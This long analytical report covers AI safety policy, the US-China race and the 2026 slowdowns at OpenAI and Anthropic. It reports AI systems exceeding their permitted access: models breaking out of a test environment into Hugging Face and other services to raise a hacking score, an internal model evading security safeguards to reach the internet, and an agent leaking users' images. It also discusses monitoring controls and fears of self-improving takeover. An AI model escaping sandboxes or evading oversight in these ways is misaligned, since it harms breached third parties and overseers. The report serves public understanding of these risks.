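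According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let a company take account of openly available models when deciding how securely to guard its own. It is less clear whether the company can also cite those models to justify weaker safeguards against misuse or accidents.

Companies still write most of the details of their safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that frameworks updated ahead of the legal deadlines sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. A law that makes a company follow its published framework protects the public more when the framework is demanding, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less.

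## Government policy and the US-China contest

Government policy could also weaken AI safeguards. Officials who fear that a rival state will take the lead in AI may loosen rules or demand faster development, and companies may then do less safety work. Rivalry between companies could have the same effect without government involvement, so evidence for the geopolitical explanation has to show that officials acted because of a foreign rival and that companies changed their safety work as a result.

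### American policy since 2025

In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked the previous administration's main executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. A new order made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy. That June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July the White House published its *2025 AI Action Plan*, titled *Winning the Race*. The plan proposed removing regulations that hold AI back and steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. But it called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks and to fund research on controlling AI systems.

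In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order he promised a "minimally burdensome" federal framework, according to the accounting firm EY. California's transparency law still took effect the following month. In 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives released a draft law that would require outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections. They also promised to avoid an approach "that would slow innovation".

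These documents show officials using a race with China to justify lighter rules, but many officials also opposed regulation for other reasons, and many companies wanted one federal rule instead of fifty state ones. Policy also changed less in practice than in language. The renamed institute still tests models, and giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that three more companies agreed to give it early versions before release.

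The military made the bluntest demand for speed. In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026 for the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" the department had to eliminate, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wanted the newest models in military use within 30 days of public release. Hegseth wrote of an "AI arms race" and adversaries but did not name China. A later strategy for warships and Marine Corps units repeats the trade-off between speed and alignment, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

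The memo covers how the Pentagon adopts AI, not how companies build it. Its 30-day deadline runs from the day a model goes on sale, so it leaves the Pentagon less time for its own tests without shortening the company's tests before release. It could still affect companies indirectly, because Hegseth made fast delivery a main criterion for buying models. That puts a supplier at a disadvantage if it needs three months to adapt its safeguards to military work. No company is known to have shortened a test for this reason.

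### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's memo also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into the department's AI contracts. Anthropic, already a supplier, insisted that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

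After negotiations failed, Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which bars it from military contracts. He also ordered military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic and gave the company six months to hand its work to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). MeriTalk reported the Pentagon's chief technology officer as saying that the department had finished about two thirds of the move to other systems by June.

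Hegseth had issued the designations under two laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions about them. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, which did not fit "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and found it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

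This is the clearest case of a government penalising a company for keeping a safeguard, but its connection to China is weaker. Hegseth's memo presents unrestricted models as part of winning a race, but the appeals court was persuaded by an argument about the reliability of military operations, which would apply even if no foreign rival were at a similar level. Judge Lin's explanation, that the government was punishing the company for criticism, does not depend on a rival either.

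Anthropic also kept both limits, so the dispute did not weaken the company's safeguard. But the safeguard applied to fewer military users afterward, because the Pentagon moved their work elsewhere. Other companies may have learned from the dispute to avoid such limits, and a company that never proposes a limit leaves no record of having dropped one. The limits restricted what a customer could do and took no time or compute from the development of a stronger model, so the dispute gives little information about testing or monitoring.

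### When security fears led to more oversight

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. The administration had promised a minimal burden, but it then began to act as a gatekeeper for the industry, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In June the administration put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials worked with the company to strengthen security before the models returned. Officials also worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave the government early access to a model for cybersecurity.

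In this case, national security concerns delayed a product. A government that fears hostile hackers has reason to keep a powerful hacking tool away from them, even if the delay costs an American company sales. The same fear can therefore be a reason both to adopt AI quickly in the military and to release it cautiously to the public.

In August the White House and the main developers agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. The White House did not publish the framework (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*; Forlini). Outsiders therefore could not check how long a review takes or whether a poor result would stop a release.

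The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Its signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
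- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everyone else

The accord had no dates. In December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

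| What each company agreed to do | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety-monitoring team | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene a board committee to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

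The last commitment is loosely worded. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" hold the meeting. Stan points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, release a new model in January and receive the first audit in the summer without missing any deadline.

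The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as Washington's response to a run of alarming safety failures, and summarises its terms as pressing ahead while the companies police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. In Gan's economic model, the accord does not change the speed of the race because it does not limit how fast any company develops.

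The accord could still increase spending on oversight. The increase is likely to vary between companies, because the text accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators working in-house by November, so they may have little to add, while Nvidia and SpaceX may have more to build. Accidents at American companies seem to have been the main cause of the accord, and rivalry with China does not explain it well. Three of the companies had reported models reaching systems outside their tests.

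### European delays and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties take effect over several years. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months, to December 2027. Duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, would start in August 2028, a year later than planned.

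The Commission's main reason for proposing the delay was that companies needed technical standards to comply, and the standards were late. That would be a reason for delay even if Europe had no rivals. But the Commission also presented the proposal as part of a drive to simplify rules and make European business more competitive. A few months earlier, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. European companies compete with American ones at least as much as with Chinese ones, so this pressure was only partly about China.

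The proposal did not postpone the separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which cover frontier models and had applied since August 2025. The European delay therefore supports the claim that worry about competitiveness can soften rules, but it gave OpenAI or Google no obvious reason to test a new model less.

Under China's 2023 rules, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion. Much of this process concerns political content, and checking for that can delay a launch without making a model less likely to break out of a test environment. A national standards committee also publishes an AI safety governance framework. The September 2025 version covers the loss of human control over AI, but the framework is guidance and has no penalties.

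Chinese laboratories have also made voluntary promises. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments that include red teaming. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a consultancy, published a framework for frontier risks, with "red lines" that a model should never cross and "yellow lines" that give earlier warning. American frameworks have a similar design. Even so, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek scored poorly in the Future of Life Institute's index, though secrecy may explain part of their low scores.

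The Chinese government also wants speed, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Like the Pentagon memo's target, this one is for using AI and does not show what laboratories spend on making models safe. Chinese developers do have rules to follow, contrary to what some American officials assume, but there is little public evidence that those rules take up as much development time as the safeguards at the leading American companies.

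### The missing budget figures

Anthropic has come closest to linking a weaker company rule to government policy. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause, citing the lack of effective regulation as well as competition. Its explanation supports the idea that light regulation weakens voluntary safeguards, but Anthropic did not say that federal policy led it to spend less on safety.

Anthropic's new policy appeared three days before the Pentagon ban, but the timing is only weak evidence that the policy was a concession to the Pentagon. The old promise was about training and releasing models, while the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on their use, which Anthropic refused to give.

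In other known cases, the pressure seems to have come from American rivals. Press coverage in April 2025 of OpenAI's shorter tests named American competitors. Chinese laboratories may have added to the pressure, since DeepSeek had surprised the industry with a cheap reasoning model that January. But nobody has published an internal decision by a frontier developer to cut a test because of China.

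No frontier developer has published its safety spending before and after a change in government policy. A fall in safety staff soon after the January 2025 order would suggest that the order had an effect. The evidence would be much stronger if managers had written that the work was no longer necessary because the government had stopped asking for the results. Official language has changed a lot and the rules have changed less, but no published figures show whether company safety budgets have changed.

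Rivalry can also make companies spend more, though mainly on security. A company that fears theft by a foreign state has reason to pay for guarded networks, tighter access and background checks. These protect the model's files from spies but do not make the model behave better. Some security measures also help contain the model. An isolated cluster, for example, is harder for a spy to enter and for a model to escape. If a company reported one combined figure for "safety and security" spending, that figure could rise even as spending on alignment research fell.

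### How much delay the American lead can absorb

A safeguard's effect on the contest depends on the size of the US lead. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and other restrictions could put Chinese models up to 9 months behind.

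Suppose American developers slow down while Chinese ones continue at the speed that both had before. The time until the Chinese models catch up would be:

| American lead | Americans 20% slower | Americans at half speed | Americans stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 20 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | 35 months | 14 months | 7 months |
| 9 months | 45 months | 18 months | 9 months |

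A two-week pause would shorten the lead by half a month. Monitoring that added 20% to all of a developer's compute would cause a one-time loss of about 1.6 months, using the calculation for OpenAI's estimate. On these figures, the country as a whole could adopt ordinary safeguards without losing its lead, but could not halt development for long.

A single company has much less room to slow down than the country as a whole. The leading American developers are far closer in capability to each other than to their Chinese rivals, so one that stopped for three months could fall behind its domestic competitors while the American lead over China stayed the same. Fear of China is therefore a poor explanation for a company skipping a two-week test, though it better explains why a government would reject a two-year pause for all developers.

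The table is also based on the assumption that Chinese progress does not depend on American models. Chinese laboratories have used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If half of their progress came from this copying, they would slow down when the Americans did, and a seven-month lead would last 28 months at half speed instead of 14. If American companies blocked distillation, the lead would no longer gain this extra time, but Chinese progress would already be slower. According to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, American developers and the US government are both clamping down on methods that Chinese companies have long relied on.

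Chip controls are the government's main way to lengthen the lead, and the US both loosened and tightened them in 2026. In January the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to buyers in China and began reviewing applications case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), required exporters to show that sales to China would not delay any American order. The presumption of refusal remained for Chinese-owned companies buying chips in most other countries.

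In November the department closed a different route. Chinese laboratories had been renting American chips in foreign data centres, which the older controls on shipments did not clearly prevent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025.

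Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips among linked sites. Data centres already above the limit have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials believe that chips leak from those countries to China. Qualifying American companies are exempt from this requirement.

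Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months, but expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The effect on the gap depends on how much each release improves. If releases came every 12 months and each brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would fall another six months behind every year. If each brought twice the improvement, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, so the average gap would grow by three months and then remain steady.

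Both cases assume a complete loss of access, which may not happen. The government can grant licences, some operators will break the rule, and Chinese chips may improve. The estimate also comes from anonymous sources. A company that wants looser controls has reason to stress the damage, although Moonshot is unlikely to want customers and investors to hear that it was slowing down.

A longer lead gives companies time for more safety work but does not make them do it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop buyers from getting around existing controls and to protect national security. BIS does not ask American developers to spend the extra months on testing. Anthropic promises in its policy to delay when it has a significant lead, but the lead must be over every competitor, including OpenAI and Google, so a slower Moonshot would not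 trigger the delay.

### The argument over slowing down alone

Opponents of unilateral restraint argue that it would let less careful developers take the lead. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies accepted part of this argument in 2026 when they signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier". They want the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI, and they say that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one laboratory from slowing down alone. Amodei has also argued for a slower pace, while warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". He wants to keep chip controls, act against distillation and try to bring China under similar limits.

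The argument depends on two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the rival would keep going, which is plausible for a government with adoption targets and many competing laboratories. The second is that the rival would be less careful. Chinese companies' low grades support this, but their models are also behind, and weaker models may need fewer safeguards. Chinese developers' habit of letting anyone download their models is stronger evidence, because a developer cannot withdraw a model or monitor its use once people have copies.

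Critics reply that the race is partly a story American officials and companies tell to resist regulation, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argued in 2025. Some facts support this. With a seven-month lead, the US could adopt many of the rules that opponents call surrender to China and still stay ahead, and the government allowed more chip sales to China in January despite speaking of a race. But the concern about losing the lead may be valid even if it is convenient for those who raise it. If the gap closed to a few weeks, even a short delay could change who leads.

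Chinese commentators make the reverse accusation, that Americans use safety as a pretext to protect their position. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published in the Chinese Communist Party-controlled newspaper Global Times, attributes the September calls for a slowdown to a wish to maintain "market dominance". It notes that Amodei's essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion on the stock market, and that the company was still signing huge deals for compute. China's Foreign Ministry responded to the essay by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". On the American side, Sacks called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself.

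Part of the accusation has an economic basis. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, told Global Times that established companies can absorb the costs of audits and tests more easily than smaller ones. If compliance costs $50 million a year, for example, it takes 0.1% of a company's $50 billion revenue but 25% of a smaller company's $200 million. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting smaller models, as California did.

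The charge of insincerity is harder to judge. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, two months after the article, and this is at least some evidence that it meant what it had said. A leader that wants to keep its position can also be right about the danger. Global Times, meanwhile, has an interest in discrediting American support for chip controls.

The two governments would still disagree about when to stop. Amodei's proposal would keep chip controls in place while asking China to accept limits on its pace, which would leave Chinese laboratories behind for as long as the limits lasted. China would have more reason to agree if it had already caught up or were given access to chips in return, but either would remove the lead that American supporters of a slowdown want to use for safety work.

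## Case histories of the 2026 slowdowns

Anthropic and OpenAI each slowed down more than once in 2026. They were competing with each other at the time and, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* notes, both were preparing to sell shares to the public. In every case they stopped only part of their work:

| Date | Company | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos | Limited access to the model, and its use by Anthropic's own researchers |
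| July to September | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, its largest planned run, and parts of the work on Astra | Smaller training runs, tests and customer products |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Work on less capable models |
| November to January at the earliest | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new advanced models | Sale of current models |

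### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

On 7 April, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model was skilled at exploiting security flaws, Axios reported. The company limited who could use it because a general release would have given attackers the same tool as the people who repair software.

Holding back a release does not necessarily slow development. Anthropic's researchers were already using a version called Mythos Preview in March, before the disclosure. Because Anthropic could still use the model to help build its successors, holding it back mainly cost the company sales.

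A limited release also protects the public only until another company builds a similar model, which took about four months in this case. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's first slowdown followed an accident in July, when two of its models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that one was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other a stronger research model. The models were trying to score higher on a hacking test. They also hacked four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

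OpenAI responded to the breach by immediately restricting frontier models in its research clusters. In August it also held back any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. When it announced that pause on 18 August, it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests, other research, and work on customer products. When it moved projects into its more secure environments, it moved safety and alignment work first. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also describes a shift of resources towards safety.

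OpenAI set stricter conditions for restarting some work than other work. Projects in the research clusters had to meet the new security requirements, such as stronger sandboxes. Before starting its largest run, OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models were aligned and its safeguards worked, which it planned to gather from smaller runs. It did not say how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders could not tell whether it had met its own condition or relaxed it.

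OpenAI described the cost of its new security standards as great but gave no figure. Experts told Forlini that the compute for investigating the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes engineers' time, delayed research and the extra compute that monitoring now takes.

It is hard to say how far the breach caused the slowdown. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made the work more urgent. OpenAI also cited its Astra model. The company's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during the development of a "Critical" model, and OpenAI slowed down even before it was certain that Astra was one.

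In September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was critical, said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, and concluded that the safeguards were now sufficient. The delay is good evidence that a written commitment can survive competition, at least for a few weeks, but OpenAI itself judged when the safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI had launched the model, as GPT-6 Astra, by 11 September, no more than five weeks after its first public warning. Astra then strained OpenAI's computing capacity so much that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The delay of a few weeks had evidently not driven customers away.

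AI companies compete for staff as well as customers, and competition for staff may have favoured the pause. Several senior people who worked on safety or ethics had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. This was his judgement, and he had no count of people who had threatened to leave.

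### The September pause

On 11 September, Siddiqui reported that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Nine days later, OpenAI paused alone. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

OpenAI disclosed other incidents. In one, an agent working on a search task found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, places the pause after these incidents.

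This pause was shorter than the one in August but covered more kinds of work. OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any other use of them with tools. The exact scope is less certain than the dates because it comes from SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report in The Verge. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the end of the pause to 1 October, 11 days after it began.

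OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems in August, but a month later a model still reached the internet. A short pause gives engineers time to fix known faults, but it may end before anyone finds the others.

On 30 November, OpenAI said that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 凤凰网. The statement came in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They argued that shared safety standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind. A company that makes this argument has reason to emphasise how much caution set it back, but the claim is plausible because OpenAI stopped training its best models while its competitors could carry on.

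Rankings are a poor measure of how much the 11-day training pause slowed OpenAI. The company was still among the three leading developers at the end of 2026, but it might have been further ahead without the pause. Rivals' releases during those 11 days are also a poor measure, because the rivals would have trained those models earlier. A training pause is more likely to affect the models that a company releases months later.

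### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

In August, four days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios noted that the two companies had swapped roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious in public. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, but they had not broken out of a sandbox. Anthropic had given them internet access by mistake.

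By 30 November Anthropic had changed course and delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.

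The two positions are compatible, because the August claim concerned models Anthropic already had and the delay concerned a stronger one. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company now required a higher standard than it had met in August. Safeguards that were good enough in August therefore fell short for the next generation of models three months later.

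Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay. But the delay was hardly independent of the Hugging Face breach. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had urged every frontier developer to act as if the breach had happened to it, so Anthropic may have been responding to a rival's accident.

Anthropic kept selling its existing products during the delay, but it moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to work such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). If 100 people spend six weeks on safety instead of building stronger models, development loses 600 weeks of work, or about 12 years for one person. The loss will be larger if they stay in their new jobs after January.

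Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reports, and adopted an experimental waiting period. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on making future models more capable. Amodei presented this as a small first step towards a speed limit. If a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one, waiting 14 days to use it loses about three days' worth of research at the old speed. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the loss would be 14 days' worth, so the rule would matter more as models became more useful for building their successors.

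Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its stock market debut, which raised a record $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). New shareholders usually want growth, so the timing suggests that Anthropic was willing to risk disappointing them. The money also made a six-week delay much easier to afford than it would have been for a smaller company that needed its next model to raise funds.

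Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would now use its staff and chips for post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a finished one. If so, the company would be presenting an ordinary gap in its schedule as a sacrifice. Another commenter replied that someone inside Anthropic would probably expose such a trick.

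The staff transfers are better evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic moved people off reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and post-training relies heavily on reinforcement learning. A company that was only moving from pretraining to post-training would have wanted to keep its reinforcement learning staff where they were. The METR evaluators working inside Anthropic may be able to check whether the transfers took place.

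It will be harder to check whether Anthropic has met its condition for restarting. After OpenAI's August pause, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should mean taking as long as it takes to reach reasonable safety standards. Anthropic named both a higher standard and an earliest date. If it starts in January, outsiders will need to know what it improved in security and alignment to tell whether it met the standard or just reached the date.

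### Why a six-week delay may not move a release by six weeks

A model's release date depends on the slowest chain of tasks leading to it. Delaying one task on that chain by six weeks delays the release by six weeks only if the rest of the chain stays the same. The release can slip by less if the task would have started late anyway, if it runs faster after the delay, or if staff use the time for work they would otherwise have done later.

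Suppose a company planned to start a 13-week pretraining run in November. Some possible effects of starting six weeks later are:

| What else changes | Delay to the release |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 weeks |
| The training data would have been two weeks late anyway | 4 weeks |
| The later run uses more chips | About 4 weeks |
| Safety work during the delay saves three weeks of testing later | 3 weeks |
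| Moving staff adds two weeks to later stages | 8 weeks |

The third case assumes that the chips available for the run double every six months. Six weeks' growth at that rate gives the company about 17% more chips, which shortens the run from 13 weeks to about 11. The company makes up almost two of the six weeks.

Several of these effects can happen at once. If the data would have been two weeks late anyway and the safety work saves three weeks of testing, a six-week delay shrinks to one week. The company could also spend the extra chips on a larger model instead of a faster run. The release would then be the full six weeks late, but customers would get a better model.

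OpenAI's two-week halt to reinforcement learning would have delayed a release by two weeks if that training was the bottleneck, and by less if the model was also waiting for safety tests. OpenAI also held back its largest run, which may have had a greater effect, but on a later model.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company has a three-month lead, delaying its next release by six weeks would use up almost half of that lead, while a one-week delay would use up less than a tenth.

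### The insiders' arguments for pacing

In June, before any of the pauses in training, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism and, a few days later, OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow development, The Decoder reported. Anthropic wanted any joint pause to be verifiable. Otherwise, a laboratory that stopped could lose its lead to one that only pretended to stop.

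The petition "Pacing the Frontier" followed in late July, soon after the Hugging Face breach. Its signatories were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Leo Gao, a signatory on OpenAI's technical staff, compared this to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Another OpenAI signatory, Alex Zhao, feared that governments would tolerate catastrophic risks to avoid falling behind, and compared the race to the Manhattan Project.

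Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that many signatories wanted the companies to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party, but did not want a pause. The petition itself did not ask for an immediate halt. This helps to explain why Altman could support it and how employees could sign it while continuing to build stronger models. Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's wording.

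Pachocki made a similar argument from inside OpenAI. In *An Alien Mind*, he wrote about keeping people in control as AI comes to exceed human intelligence. OpenAI later cited his view that the rapid rise of machine intelligence, and the possibility that AI will improve itself, call for "extreme caution". The company said it would support international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. Pachocki also told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace of development across laboratories and countries.

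Amodei made the most detailed case for slowing down in his September essay, where he gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

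That forecast is the weakest part of his argument, since one breach gives little information about how quickly the danger will grow. His argument about what to do with the extra time is stronger. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now test ways to prevent this. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

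His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination in the second step were legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. The evaluators also matter for the later steps, because they could confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed limit.

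His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed legislation on risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He also wanted the law to block the training or release of models above certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match. But he still considered a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", because it would delay AI's benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

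Altman and Brockman's essay appeared the same day and was less specific. They proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and the limit would rise as confidence in safety methods grew. Companies would need safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Such a limit needs a measure of intelligence that works for every company. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki conceded that perplexity is hard to compare across laboratories and does not fully capture the abilities a model gains from reasoning before it answers. A company could therefore stay below a perplexity limit while its models became much better at hacking or research. OpenAI's figures also came from its private code, so outsiders could not check them.

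### Whether slowing down suits the leaders

Sceptics point out that the companies calling for slower AI development are already ahead. Both Global Times and David Sacks accused them of wanting to protect their position, and the accusation has some logic. Suppose a leader is three months ahead of its closest rival, and a common rule makes both develop at half speed. The rival then needs six months instead of three to reach the leader's present position. The leader can sell the better product for twice as long, although it must also wait longer for its own next product.

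If only the leader drops to half speed, its rival catches up in six months. The accusation of self-interest is therefore more convincing against proposals for joint limits than against the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on themselves.

Even those pauses could have commercial advantages. They can win over nervous customers, employees and lawmakers, and they make a company's call for regulation look more sincere. A company that is short of chips may also lose less from a pause if it can use the freed chips to serve customers. OpenAI had such a shortage in September, when it closed new sign-ups for ChatGPT Pro. It paused nine days later, but there is no evidence that the shortage influenced that decision, and the unauthorised internet access is enough to explain it.

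Amodei openly argues that a safety-minded company should try to lead. He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices pressure others to copy them. In his second essay he describes asking people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them. After a few candidates do this, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. This is his own account, but it describes a way competition could strengthen safeguards.

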